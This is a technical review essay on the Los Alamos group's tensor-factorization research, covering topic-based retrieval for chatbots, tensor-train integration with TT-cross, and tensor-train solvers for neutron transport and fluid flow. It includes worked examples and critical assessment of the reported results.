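Typical questions were how many authors a paper had or how many papers covered a topic. The number of authors is in a paper's record, which GPT-4 alone could not look up, so any database of those records would have helped. The number of papers on a topic depends on how the factorization grouped them, so GPT-4 could hardly have known it. The comparison shows the benefit of access to the database, but it did not include a version of SMART-SLIC without the factorization, so it cannot isolate the factorization's benefit.

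In *HEAL*, Bhattarai, Barron and colleagues (2024) used the topics to retrain the model that produces the embeddings. The training moves documents with the same topic closer together and pushes others apart. It does this at every level of the topic tree and gives broader levels more weight (4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 for a three-level tree). They also used a language model to write questions about each abstract and labeled each question with its abstract's topics, so that training would bring questions closer to documents on the same topics.

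The right document was among the first ten results for 73.1% of generated questions, up from 41.5%, a large gain on a task with known answers. But the comparison was with the original model, which had no extra training on these subjects or questions. Bhattarai and colleagues argued that a comparison with methods that ignore the topic tree would be unfair. Such a comparison, or one with topics from another clustering program, would have shown how much the factorization contributed. Other scores improved even more, such as an F1 score for papers on materials that rose from 0.65 to 0.99, but they measure agreement with the factorization's own topics, on which the model had been trained.

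The group came closest to isolating the effect of the factorization in a study of New Mexico law. For *Bridging Legal Knowledge and AI*, Barron, Eren and colleagues (2025) collected the state's constitution, 28,251 sections of its statutes and 15,799 court cases. They compared a single vector store for each type of document with separate stores for each topic. The separate stores performed better for every type of document, especially court cases, which are long and loosely structured.

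However, Barron and colleagues always searched the store that contained the right document, which makes the task much easier. The statutes had 985 lowest-level topics, with about 29 sections each. If each topic had its own store, ten results chosen at random from an average store would include the right section about a third of the time, compared with about one time in 2,800 for the full collection. An arbitrary division into equally small stores would have had the same advantage. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet found a way to choose the right topic for a question.

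They also asked their system and four other chatbots 25 questions about New Mexico law. Their system answered 215 when asked how many of the state's Supreme Court cases mention habeas corpus. Two versions of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini gave no number, and an Nvidia model gave an invented figure of more than 1,300. This again shows that a database helps answer questions about quantities. Even with retrieval, their system made an error about a child-support case from 1955, suggesting that the court had probably considered the Uniform Interstate Family Support Act, which dates from the 1990s.

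*Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (Barron, 2025), a dissertation that appeared online in October 2026, brings together much of this work. It describes a system that matches both questions and documents to the topic tree, which could address the problem left open in the legal study. Barron also uses factorization to predict missing links in a knowledge graph. The product WH has a value for every entry of a table, including entries left out of the fit, and a high value suggests a link. In one test, Barron hid the labels of some materials. The known superconductors among them scored clearly higher than the other materials, with the dividing line near 0.5. This test is more direct evidence that factorization is useful than the chatbot experiments are, because the factorization itself produces the predictions.

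## 2022 to 2023: Computing integrals in many dimensions

When members of the Los Alamos group turned to integration, they compressed known functions to calculate with them, rather than factoring data to find latent features. The factors no longer had to be interpretable, so the group could drop the requirement that they be nonnegative.

Boian Alexandrov, Gianmarco Manzini, Erik Skau, Duc Truong and Radoslav Vuchkov combined standard integration rules for one variable with the tensor train and the TT-cross algorithm in *Challenging the Curse of Dimensionality in Multidimensional Numerical Integration* (*Mathematics*, January 2023).

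### One large sum as a product of small ones

To integrate a function of one variable, a computer evaluates it at several points, multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. Simpson's rule on the interval from 0 to 1, for example, uses the points 0, ½ and 1 with the weights 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, and it is exact for polynomials up to degree 3. With three variables, the rule applies to every combination of points, and the weights multiply:

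integral ≈ the sum over all i, j and k of w(i) w(j) w(k) F(i, j, k)

If F is a tensor train, then F(i, j, k) = G₁(i) G₂(j) G₃(k). Only w(i) and G₁(i) depend on i, so the sum over i can be done separately, and the same goes for j and k:

integral ≈ [sum over i of w(i) G₁(i)] × [sum over j of w(j) G₂(j)] × [sum over k of w(k) G₃(k)]

The first bracket is a row, the second is a small matrix and the third is a column. Each is a weighted sum over a single variable.

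For example, the function x²y + z is the row (x², 1) times the matrix with rows (y, 0) and (0, 1) times the column with entries 1 and z. Applying Simpson's rule to each entry turns the row into (1/3, 1), the matrix into one with rows (1/2, 0) and (0, 1), and the column into one with entries 1 and 1/2. The row times the matrix is (1/6, 1), and that times the column is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3, the exact integral. The direct sum would have 27 terms.

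With d variables, n points for each and all ranks equal to r, the calculation takes about dnr² + dr² steps, each a multiplication and an addition. For 100 variables, 100 points and rank 10, that is about a million steps. The number of steps is proportional to the number of variables as long as the ranks stay the same.

The factors of x²y + z are visible in its formula, but this is rarely true of a more complicated function, especially one that exists only as a computer program. For such functions, TT-cross can build the train from selected values.

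### Rebuilding a matrix from a few rows and columns

TT-cross relies on a way of approximating a matrix known as the CUR or cross approximation:

A ≈ C S⁻¹ R

C consists of r columns of A, R consists of r rows, and S is the r-by-r block where they cross. The U in CUR is the middle factor, here S⁻¹. If S is invertible, the formula reproduces the chosen rows and columns exactly. It also gives the other entries exactly if A has rank r, but only estimates them if the rank is higher. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, an approximation with r = 10 uses 19,900 of the million entries.

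The choice of rows and columns matters, as a small matrix shows:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With r = 2, suppose we choose rows 1 and 2 and columns 1 and 2. S then has the rows (8, 4) and (4, 3). Its determinant is 8 × 3 − 4 × 4 = 8, and its inverse has the rows (3/8, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1). Only the entry in row 3 and column 3 is left to estimate. Row 3 of C is (2, 1), and multiplying it by S⁻¹ gives (1/4, 0). The formula therefore approximates row 3 as a quarter of row 1, which gives an estimate of 2/4 = 0.5 for the missing entry, whose true value is 1.

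Other choices do worse:

| Chosen rows and columns | Determinant of S | True value of the remaining entry | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

In each case, the error times the determinant of S equals the determinant of the whole matrix, which is 4. This equality holds for every 3-by-3 matrix when r = 2, so the block with the largest determinant gives the smallest error. The formula fails for rows 1 and 2 with columns 1 and 3 because S then has a determinant of zero and no inverse.

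A block with a large determinant is also a good choice for larger matrices. The size of the determinant is called the block's volume, and the search for a block with a large volume is called maxvol. Truong and colleagues point out that finding the block with the largest volume is NP-hard, so programs look for one with a large volume instead. A typical program starts with some columns and swaps rows in and out as long as the volume grows. It then keeps those rows, improves the columns in the same way, and repeats.

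### Repeating the step along the chain

*Learning Feynman Diagrams with Tensor Trains* (2022) explains how TT-cross extends the matrix approximation to a tensor train by applying it once for each link. The example is again the function x²y + z on the 27 grid points.

The first step lays the tensor out as a matrix with three rows, one for each value of x, and nine columns, one for each combination of y and z. This matrix has rank 2. Suppose the algorithm chooses the rows x = 0 and x = 1 and the columns (y, z) = (1, 0) and (0, 1). S then has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). The row of C for x = ½ is (¼, 1), and multiplying it by S⁻¹ gives (¾, ¼), which means that

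f(½, y, z) = ¾ f(0, y, z) + ¼ f(1, y, z)

The first core therefore consists of the rows (1, 0), (¾, ¼) and (0, 1).

The remaining factor, R, contains the two slices f(0, y, z) = z and f(1, y, z) = y + z. With 100 variables, such slices would still be far too large to store, so the program records only which values of x it has chosen. The second step rearranges the slices into a matrix with six rows, one for each combination of slice and y, and three columns, one for each value of z. The algorithm again chooses two rows, for example those for (x, y) = (0, 0) and (1, 1). The second core then has the rows (1, 0) and (1 − y, y), and the last core contains the chosen rows themselves, z and 1 + z.

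Simpson's rule turns these cores into the row (2/3, 1/3), the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2), and the column with entries 1/2 and 3/2. Their product is again 2/3, although the cores differ from those taken directly from the formula.

A tensor with 100 indices of 100 values each has 100⁹⁹ columns in the first step, too many for the algorithm to search. It instead starts with a few combinations of index values and improves them by sweeping back and forth along the chain. *Quantics Tensor Cross Interpolation for High-Resolution, Parsimonious Representations of Multivariate Functions* (2023) describes one version. At each link, the program keeps the current choices for the indices further to the left and right, and evaluates the function for every combination of values of the two indices next to the link. With 100 values per index and rank 10, this gives a table of at most 1,000 by 1,000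 entries, from which the program chooses new rows and columns. It repeats the sweeps until the estimated error is below a set tolerance.

Physicists usually call the method tensor cross interpolation. The lecture notes *Who can compete with quantum computers* (2026) class it as active learning, a machine learning term, because the algorithm selects which entries to evaluate next.

The theory is weaker for tensors than for matrices. In a tensor train, the choices usually have to be nested. For example, the combination x = 1, y = 1 is allowed in the second step because x = 1 was among the choices in the first. Nesting makes the train exact at the sampled points. *Quasioptimality of maximum-volume cross interpolation of tensors* (2013) proves that choosing the blocks with the largest determinants keeps the error within a bounded factor of the best possible. It also notes that these choices are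 generally not nested, so the two properties generally cannot be combined. Errors at one link also carry over to the next, and multiplying by the inverse of a nearly singular block can magnify them. In practice, the method works well when a low-rank train exists. According to *Tensor cross interpolation approach for quantum impurity problems* (2025), it is "empirically known" that the algorithm almost always finds one.

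### Peaks that the samples miss

Suppose a function of ten variables is zero except in a peak that spans a tenth of the range of each variable. The peak fills only 10⁻¹⁰ of the volume. TT-cross samples along lines parallel to the axes, and a line crosses the peak only if its nine fixed coordinates are all in the right range, which is true of one line in a billion. If the program starts away from the peak, every value it samples is zero. A tensor train of zeros fits these values perfectly, so the program stops and returns zero as the integral. This can happen even if the function has rank 1, as it does when the peak is a product of ten one-variable functions.

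This matters for the crystal calculations because the Boltzmann factor is sharply concentrated around the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy. Truong and colleagues report that standard TT-cross often gave high ranks or large errors for this factor. Their 2025 method starts from the known position of the peak.

A program can also find one peak and miss another. *Inchworm tensor train hybridization expansion quantum impurity solver* (2025) gives the example of a function that equals a if all indices are 0 or all are 1, and b otherwise. An exact tensor train for this function needs a rank of at most 3. But the search changes only two indices at a time, so when there are many indices, it can't jump from one special point to the other. Every value in between is b, so the program gets no sign that there is another peak to find. The paper adds random noise to the search, which reduces the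 problem with almost no extra computation.

The sampled entries cannot reveal such a mistake. As *Time-dependent variational Monte Carlo without bias* (2026) explains, the train agrees exactly with the function at the chosen points, called pivots, and interpolates everywhere else. Testing it at the pivots therefore always gives zero error. Testing at new random points is better and can expose a widespread error, but a million of them would have only about one chance in 10,000 of hitting the ten-variable peak above.

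No other way of choosing the samples solves the problem completely, because two functions can have the same values at every sampled point and still have very different integrals. Ruling this out requires other information about the function, such as where its peaks are or how steep it can be. Repeating the calculation with a higher rank or a different starting point is a sensible check, but every run may miss the same peak, just as repeated runs of NMF can all give the same wrong number of sources.

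### The 2023 tests

For the 2023 paper, the team integrated functions over a cube with sides from 0 to 1. They divided each side into N equal intervals and applied one of several standard rules within each interval, including Simpson's rule and the more accurate Gauss-Legendre rules. They used TT-cross to build a tensor train of each function's values. The exact integrals were known, so the team could measure the final error directly.

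The Genz functions in the table come from a standard collection that the mathematician Alan Genz published in the 1980s. The ranks follow from the functions' formulas.

| Function | Variables | Exact rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smooth function | 10 to 100 | – | Error fell at the expected rate, whatever the number of variables |
| Genz-4, a bell-shaped curve | 10 to 200 | 1 | Error fell at the expected rate, but its size depended on the number of variables |
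| Genz-5, an exponential | 10 to 200 | 1 | Same as for Genz-4 |
| ANOVA, with a kink in every variable | Various | 1 | Error near the computer's rounding error if the kinks lay on interval boundaries |
| A sum with one irregular high derivative | 10 | 2 | Behaved as the theory predicts |
| Genz-2, a product of single peaks | 10 to 500 | 1 | Much more accurate than Monte Carlo in a similar time |

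Doubling N should divide the error by four for the trapezoidal rule and by 16 for Simpson's rule, and the measured errors fell by these factors. This confirms that the tensor train did not reduce the accuracy of the rules. The paper also proves that the total error is at most the error of the rule plus a term for the error of the tensor train. The second term is small if the train is accurate over the whole grid, but TT-cross cannot guarantee that accuracy.

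In the ANOVA test, accuracy depended on whether the kinks fell on the boundaries between intervals. With the kinks at ½, one interval per variable gave a poor result, while two or four gave an almost exact one. With the kinks at ¾, only four intervals worked. In the successful cases, the function was a straight line within every interval, which the rule integrates exactly. The user therefore has to know where the kinks are or use a much finer grid.

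The team set the tolerance of TT-cross to 10⁻¹⁶ and typically observed ranks of 5 to 10, which is surprisingly high because most of the functions have an exact rank of 1 or 2. The tolerance is smaller than the relative rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the extra ranks probably reflect rounding errors. The extra ranks did little harm here, because even a rank of 10 takes little computation.

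### The comparison with Monte Carlo

The Monte Carlo method estimates an integral by averaging the function over random points. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of points, regardless of the number of variables, so each additional correct digit requires 100 times as many points. The team compared their method with two programs from a public library called GAIL, which choose points that are spread more evenly than random ones and usually converge faster. The function was Genz-2, the product over all variables of

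4 / (π(1 + (x − 1)²))

The test function has an integral of exactly 1. With 10 to 500 variables, the tensor-train method's errors were up to ten orders of magnitude smaller than those of the GAIL programs for comparable running times.

This function is difficult for plain Monte Carlo. With 500 variables, its values vary so widely that the average over a million random points would have a standard error of nearly 30, although the true answer is 1. But it is the easiest possible function for a tensor train, because each factor depends on one variable and the integral is a one-dimensional integral raised to the 500th power. TT-cross got the right answer without being given this structure, which is a useful check of the software. The result is little guide to performance on functions whose variables depend on one another, where the rank is higher and Monte Carlo may well be faster. The team did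 not compare the two methods on such a function. They claim only that the approach is competitive if the function is sufficiently regular and has a low-rank tensor train.

Others had already shown that the approach works in even more dimensions. In *Parallel cross interpolation for high-precision calculation of high-dimensional integrals* (2019), Dolgov and Savostyanov computed an integral in more than a thousand dimensions to more than a hundred decimal digits. Vysotsky, Smirnov and Tyrtyshnikov applied tensor trains to functions with singularities in *Tensor-Train Numerical Integration of Multivariate Functions with Singularities* (2021) and credited the basic idea to earlier work. The Los Alamos team cited both papers. Their main contribution was to show how to combine tensor trains with a range of standard integration rules and to analyse the resulting error.

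### Functions with no low-rank form

Some simple functions do not compress well. Suppose f(x, y) is 1 where x is at least y and 0 elsewhere. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, its values form a triangle of ones, and this matrix has rank 100. Even the best approximation of rank 10 has a relative error of about 14%. The rank is high because the edge between the zeros and ones is diagonal. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½ has rank 1, because its edge is parallel to an axis. The kinks in the ANOVA test are also parallel to the axes, so that test did not cover diagonal edges.

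With many variables, the rank can become extremely large. Take 100 variables that can each be 0 or 1, and select half of all pairs of variables at random. Let the function be 1 if an even number of the selected pairs have both members equal to 1, and −1 otherwise. A computer can evaluate this function in microseconds, but cutting the chain in the middle separates about 1,250 of the selected pairs, and the rank there is typically around 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵. Reordering the variables solved the problem for the product of 50 separate pairs described earlier, but it does not help here because every order separates many of the selected pairs. A train of much lower rank would also be a poor approximation.

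TT-cross always depends on an assumption about the function. *Learning quantum functions using tensor cross interpolation* (2026) states its assumptions in advance and uses them to show that a suitable tensor network exists. Nobody has such a proof for most functions in physics. A researcher can run TT-cross and check whether the rank stays low, but a low rank can also mean that the algorithm has missed part of the function.

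### Project 20230067DR

The 2023 paper acknowledges three internal Los Alamos grants. One of them, 20230067DR, also funded the crystal calculations of 2025. The papers do not give that project's title or leader.

DR stands for Directed Research, the largest category in the laboratory's program for funding its own research. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development Program FY23 Annual Progress Report*, a DR project receives about $2 million a year for three years, and the laboratory funded 59 of them in fiscal year 2023. The group's earlier project on tensor networks for big data, which ran from 2019 to 2021, was also a DR project, according to the laboratory's *Tensor Team* page.

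If 20230067DR began in fiscal year 2023, as its number suggests, and ran for the usual three years, it lasted from October 2022 to September 2025. The papers that acknowledge it fit these dates. They include *Tensor-Train WENO Scheme for Compressible Flows* (2024) and *A Tensor Train-Based Isogeometric Solver for Large-Scale 3D Poisson Problems* (2025), both on solving differential equations. By August 2026, the group was acknowledging a new grant, 20260495ER, in *Tensor-Train Isogeometric Analysis for Large-Scale Three-Dimensional Linear Elasticity* (2026). ER stands for Exploratory Research, a category whose projects typically receive about $350,000 a year.

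## 2023 to 2026: Solving differential equations in tensor-train form

To compute an integral, the Los Alamos group compressed a function that it could evaluate at any point. In a differential equation, the function is unknown, and the equation only relates its values at neighboring points. In 2023 the group published tensor-train solvers for Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism and for the motion of neutrons, and it later added solvers for fluids, plasmas and elastic solids. These solvers keep both the unknown function and the equation in compressed form throughout the calculation.

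### A large matrix as a sum of small products

A computer usually solves a differential equation by replacing the function with its values on a grid and the derivatives with differences between neighboring values. Diffusion in one dimension involves the second derivative. With a grid spacing of 1, the negative of the second derivative at a point is approximately twice the value there minus the two neighboring values. For three grid points, with the function set to zero outside the grid, this gives a matrix L with the rows (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2).

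In two dimensions, the values form a table U(i, j), and the diffusion operator A adds the differences in both directions:

(AU)(i, j) = the sum over all k of L(i, k) U(k, j) + the sum over all k of L(j, k) U(i, k)

With 1,000 points in each direction, U has a million values, so A as an ordinary matrix has a million rows and columns, or 10¹² entries. But the formula uses only L, which is 1,000 by 1,000. Mathematicians write this as

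A = L ⊗ I + I ⊗ L

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product. Here the left matrix acts on the first index and the right matrix on the second. The identity matrix I leaves its index unchanged.

For example, let U(i, j) = a(i) b(j) with a = (1, 2, 1) and b = (1, 1, 1). Then La = (0, 2, 0) and Lb = (1, 0, 1), so AU is the product of (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1) plus the product of (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Its rows are (1, 0, 1), (4, 2, 4) and (1, 0, 1). This calculation does not require forming the nine-by-nine matrix A.

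Truong, Ortega and colleagues (2023) introduce their method in *Tensor Networks for Solving Realistic Time-independent Boltzmann Neutron Transport Equation* with the three-dimensional version of the operator, L ⊗ I ⊗ I + I ⊗ L ⊗ I + I ⊗ I ⊗ L. This sum has the same pattern as x + y + z, so it is an exact tensor train of rank 2, except that its cores contain small matrices instead of single numbers. Each core of the operator acts only on the matching core of the function.

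### Cutting the rank back

In the example, U has rank 1 and AU has rank 2. In general, applying an operator to a train multiplies their ranks, and adding two trains adds their ranks. If a program applied an operator of rank 3 at each of ten time steps, the rank could grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

Often much of this growth is redundant. If a and b are both (1, 0, −1), then La = 2a and Lb = 2b. AU then consists of two identical terms, 2a(i) b(j), which a single term, 4a(i) b(j), can replace exactly. A procedure called TT-rounding finds such savings, and also approximate ones. As *Tensor-Train WENO Scheme for Compressible Flows* describes, it sweeps along the chain once to put the cores into a standard form. It then sweeps back, applies the singular value decomposition at each link and drops the smallest components. The user sets a tolerance ε, and the rounded train Y satisfies

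‖X − Y‖ ≤ ε‖X‖

The procedure works on one core at a time, so it never builds the full tensor.

Many problems also require solving AX = B for an unknown train X. The group mostly uses an existing algorithm called AMEn (alternating minimal energy). It starts with a guess for X, holds every core but one fixed, and chooses the remaining core to satisfy the equation as closely as possible. Since X depends linearly on any single core, this is a small, ordinary linear problem. The algorithm then moves to the next core, sweeping back and forth and adjusting the ranks.

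The quantized tensor train (QTT) compresses the individual cores as well. It writes a long index in binary and treats each digit as a separate index, so a list of 1,024 values becomes a tensor with ten indices of two values each. For example, if entry i of the list is exp(−i), then entry 5 is exp(−4) × exp(−1), because 5 is 4 + 1. Every entry is a product of one factor per binary digit, so the tensor has rank 1 and takes 20 numbers to store.

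Difference matrices such as L also compress well. Moving to a neighboring grid point means adding or subtracting 1 in binary. At each digit, the chain only has to pass on whether there is a carry, a borrow or neither. The rank is therefore at most 3, however fine the grid.

### Neutrons in a plutonium cube

Truong and colleagues applied these methods to the equation that determines whether a piece of nuclear material can sustain a chain reaction. The unknown is the angular flux ψ, which describes how many neutrons travel through each position r in each direction Ω with each energy E. Position takes three numbers, direction two and energy one, so ψ has six variables. In a steady state it satisfies

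Ω·∇ψ + σψ = ∫∫ σₛ ψ(r, Ω′, E′) dΩ′ dE′ + (1/k) ∫∫ χνσ_f ψ(r, Ω′, E′) dΩ′ dE′

The left side describes the neutrons that leave a given state by flying on or colliding with a nucleus. The first term on the right describes neutrons that scatter into the state from other directions and energies, and the second describes neutrons released by fission. The cross sections σ, σₛ and σ_f give the probabilities per unit distance of any collision, of scattering and of fission. ν is the average number of neutrons per fission, and χ describes their energies.

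The number k is an eigenvalue, so the equation has a nonzero solution only for particular values of k. If k is 1, the material is critical and the chain reaction just sustains itself. The number of neutrons grows if k is above 1 and falls toward zero if k is below 1. Truong and colleagues also solved a second version of the equation, which leaves out the factor 1/k and adds the term αψ/v on the left, where v is the neutrons' speed. In this version, the eigenvalue α is the rate at which the number of neutrons grows.

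They divided the energies into 256 groups, chose 128 directions and used up to 512 grid points along each spatial axis. The finest grid gives 512³ × 128 × 256, or about 4.4 × 10¹², unknowns. At eight bytes each, they would take up 35 terabytes. (The paper puts this flux at 4.4 terabytes, which appears to be the number of entries, not bytes.)

Each term of the equation becomes a sum of Kronecker products. The term for motion along x, for example, takes differences in x, averages neighboring values in y and z, multiplies by the x component of the direction, and leaves the energy unchanged. The faces through which neutrons can enter depend on the signs of the direction's three components, so each term has eight versions. Truong and colleagues wrote these products down directly and converted their matrices to QTT format.

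To find k, the program starts with random guesses for k and the flux. It calculates the scattering and fission from the current flux, uses AMEn to solve for a new flux, and multiplies k by the ratio of fission neutrons produced by the new flux to those produced by the old one. It repeats these steps until the values settle. To find α, it tries different values until the corresponding k is 1.

The first test was a slab of plutonium-239, for which k is known to be exactly 1. The estimates approached 1 as the number of directions increased from 2 to 32, and compression changed them by only about 10⁻⁷.

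The main test was a 10-centimeter cube of plutonium alloy, a variant of Jezebel, a nearly spherical assembly that researchers used in 1954 and 1955 to determine the alloy's critical mass. Truong and colleagues compared their program with PARTISN, the laboratory's established neutron code. For k, the results were:

| Points per axis | PARTISN | Tensor train, 10 cores | Speed-up in processor time | Stored flux | Difference in k |
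|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1,131 s on 72 cores | 38 s | 217 | 1.03 MB | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 256 | 5,344 s on 144 cores | 57 s | 1,349 | 0.98 MB | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 512 | 6,062 s on 1,152 cores | 92 s | 7,564 | 1.15 MB | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The speed-up of more than 7,500 is in processor time, which is the running time multiplied by the number of cores. The running time itself fell by a factor of 66, still a large gain for a desktop computer. For α, the largest speed-up in processor time was about 4,400.

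The accuracy is good, though not quite as good as the abstract of the journal version, *Tensor networks for solving the time-independent Boltzmann neutron transport equation*, suggests. The abstract gives an error below 10⁻⁵, but the differences in k in the 2023 results are three to seven times that. PARTISN's value of k changed by only 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ between the coarsest and finest grids, so its result on the coarsest grid was closer to its best value than the tensor-train result on the finest grid was. The finest grid, which gave the largest speed-up, was therefore unnecessary for computing k alone to this accuracy. Even so, the tensor-train run on the finest grid used about 1/88 of the processor time that PARTISN used on the coarsest.

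### The yottabyte figure

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Tensor network approach achieves record yottabyte compression solving neutron transport equations* (2024) announced the result. A yottabyte is 10²⁴ bytes, or a trillion terabytes. The yottabyte figure is for the matrix on the left side of the equation, not the flux. On the finest grid, this matrix has 4.4 × 10¹² rows and the same number of columns. Stored in full at eight bytes per entry, it would take up about 155 yottabytes. Truong and colleagues give 131,072 zettabytes, which is the same size in binary units. Based on their compression ratio, the tensor-train version contains about 54,000 numbers and takes up less than half a megabyte.

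Nobody stored the full 155-yottabyte matrix, and no other method would need to, because nearly all of it is zeros. Each row has at most eight nonzero entries, one for each corner of a grid cell, so the nonzero entries would take up about 280 terabytes. PARTISN does not store even those. It sweeps through the grid and calculates each cell from the neighbors it has just finished. The 11 exabytes in the group's earlier factorization record were also nearly all zeros.

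The saving in flux storage matters more in practice. PARTISN stores only the total flux over all directions, which takes 275 gigabytes on the finest grid, while the tensor train stores the flux in every direction in about one megabyte. The compact matrix could also allow methods that find several eigenvalues at once.

### Reactors with several materials

The plutonium cube is an unusually easy case because it is made of one alloy, so the cross sections are the same at every point and add nothing to the rank. In a reactor, neutrons pass through fuel, metal and water, and the cross sections change abruptly at every boundary. On a two-dimensional grid, a rectangular block with sides parallel to the axes adds only one product to the table of cross sections. A round fuel rod 100 cells across needs about 30 products for an exact description, because its width differs from row to row.

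The group tried such problems in Ortega, Truong and colleagues (2026), *Tensor Train Neutron Transport Applied to Nuclear Reactor Problems*. The matrices still compressed substantially, although less than for a single material. But the compression made the flux and the eigenvalue much less accurate, and the calculations took longer because the ranks grew. In the worst cases, the solver oscillated and never converged.

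Ortega and colleagues conclude that the methods may be unacceptable for reactor physics for now. They suspect that the solver needs preconditioning, which transforms the equations into a form that is easier to solve. They also suggest using tensor trains for quick, rough comparisons of early designs, if someone can develop an efficient solver. These negative results are valuable because they come from the method's developers and concern the application where it had looked most impressive.

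### Gas flows and shock waves

*Tensor-Train WENO Scheme for Compressible Flows* applies the approach to the Euler equations, which describe a gas without friction. Their solutions can include shock waves, where density and pressure jump. WENO ("weighted essentially non-oscillatory") is a standard method for such flows. It estimates the flow between two grid points from three overlapping groups of points and gives very little weight to any group that contains a jump.

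Calculating the weights requires dividing one tensor train by another, and the format has no direct rule for this. The team therefore used TT-cross to rebuild the result from selected grid points. Each calculation of the weights runs TT-cross ten times per spatial direction. For smooth flows, the errors closely matched those of the ordinary WENO method.

| Test | Structure | Finest grid | Speed-up |
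|---|---|---|---|
| Moving vortex | Varies in two dimensions | 320 × 320 × 320 | 102 |
| Smooth waves | Vary in three dimensions, low rank | 320 × 320 × 320 | 35 to 65 |
| Shock tube | Varies in one dimension | 640 × 640 × 640 | More than 1,000 |
| Mach 10 shock hitting a wedge | Oblique shocks | 960 × 240 × 240 | Not reported |
| Heavy and light fluids mixing | Fine, irregular structures | 120 × 480 × 120 | Not reported |

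The speed-up depends strongly on the number of grid points. For the vortex, both programs took about the same time with 40 points per axis, but the tensor-train program was 102 times as fast with 320. Doubling the number of points per axis makes the full array eight times as large, but a tensor train of fixed rank only twice as large.

The largest figure comes from the easiest problem, a one-dimensional shock tube that the team solved on a three-dimensional grid, where the solution has rank 1. The ordinary program could run with at most 160 points per axis, so the team extrapolated its running time to 640. In practice, one would solve this problem in one dimension, where there is little to compress.

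The shock at the wedge is a much harder test because it meets the floor at 60 degrees, so the jump is in a different place in each row of grid points, as in the triangle of ones from the previous section. The rank of the starting state is about 0.58 times the number of rows, or about 140 for 240 rows. TT-cross failed to build this state, so the team assembled it row by row. The rank increased further as reflected shocks formed. The tensor-train program still reproduced the shocks well, but the paper reports no gain in speed for this test.

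The mixing fluids caused a similar problem, because small structures kept appearing as the flow developed. TT-rounding applies one tolerance to the whole grid, so a looser tolerance would reduce the rank near the jumps but blur fine details elsewhere. The team suggested dividing the grid into regions with different tolerances, but did not test this.

Danis, Truong and colleagues (2024) found another way to divide in *High-order Tensor-Train Finite Volume Method for Shallow Water Equations*, which deals with flows such as ocean currents and tides. They approximated the reciprocal of the water's depth with a Taylor series. If the depth is 1 + s and s is small, its reciprocal is about 1 − s + s², which requires only addition and multiplication. For s = 0.1, this gives 0.91, and the true value is about 0.909. Their solver ran up to 124 times as fast as the ordinary version and kept its order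 of accuracy in all the tests.

### Curved shapes

Most of these solvers work on a rectangular box. On an ordinary grid, a curved boundary raises the rank for the same reason an oblique shock does. *A Tensor Train-Based Isogeometric Solver for Large-Scale 3D Poisson Problems* avoids this by describing the curved object as a distorted cube and solving the equation on the cube. It represents both the object's shape and the solution with splines, the smooth piecewise curves used in computer-aided design.

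The distortion then appears in the equation as extra coefficients. For example, a quarter of a flat ring has curved edges in x and y, but it becomes a rectangle when described by the distance r from the center and the angle θ. In these coordinates, the diffusion equation has the coefficients r and 1/r, which each have rank 1 because they depend only on r. More complicated shapes have coefficients that mix the variables, and the solver compresses these with TT-cross. The team solved problems with up to hundreds of millions of unknowns this way.

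The method therefore works well if the coefficients have a low rank, which is likely for smooth, moderately distorted shapes. It helps less with a shock moving through the object, because the shock's position is not known in advance. In August 2026, *Tensor-Train Isogeometric Analysis for Large-Scale Three-Dimensional Linear Elasticity* extended the method to the deformation of solids. The group had released a solver for electrically charged gases a month earlier.

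### Errors that accumulate over time

A simulation that rounds its result at every time step makes a small error each time. If 10,000 steps each add a relative error of 10⁻⁶ and the errors neither cancel nor fade, the final error is about 1%. A tighter rounding tolerance reduces this error but raises the ranks and the running time.

The WENO study links the tolerance to the grid. Halving the grid spacing h divides the error of the ordinary method by 32, so the rounding error should fall just as quickly. The team therefore set

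ε = C h^(7/2) / ‖U‖

The size ‖U‖ grows as the grid becomes finer, so ε decreases in proportion to h⁵. The user still has to choose C for each problem. In the vortex test, the solver lost accuracy when C was too large. When C was too small, the ranks were mostly higher than those of the exact solution, possibly because the solver was storing numerical noise. In the test with smooth waves, ε fell to about 10⁻¹² on the finest grid, but TT-cross tended to stall at an error of about 10⁻¹¹, which slowed the program.

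Another option is to avoid time steps. *Tensor Network Space-Time Spectral Collocation Method* (2024) treats time as a fourth index alongside the three dimensions of space and solves for all times at once, so rounding errors can't build up from one step to the next. But if the equation is nonlinear, the program has to improve its guess repeatedly with Newton's method. In each round, it recalculates the coefficients from the current guess and compresses them again.

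The most recent paper, *A hybrid TT/QTT discontinuous Galerkin method with fixed-matrix upwinding* (Adak, Vuchkov and colleagues, 2026), returns to neutrons and models their behavior over time. The work is no longer purely a Los Alamos project, as none of the five authors lists the laboratory as an affiliation. Boian Alexandrov lists the company Tensor Medium and the University of New Mexico.

Their method takes values from the side the neutrons come from, which keeps the calculation stable. This side depends on the direction of flight. If μ is the component of the direction along an axis, the difference matrix for that axis is

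μC + |μ|D

The matrix C computes the derivative from the average of the values on both sides of each cell boundary, and D corrects for the jump between them. The same two matrices apply to every direction and energy, so six Kronecker products describe all motion in three dimensions. For a single material on a uniform grid, Adak and colleagues prove an upper bound on the rank of the operator that does not depend on the number of grid cells, directions or energy groups. They have no such bound for the rank of the flux, which also depends on the starting state and changes over time.

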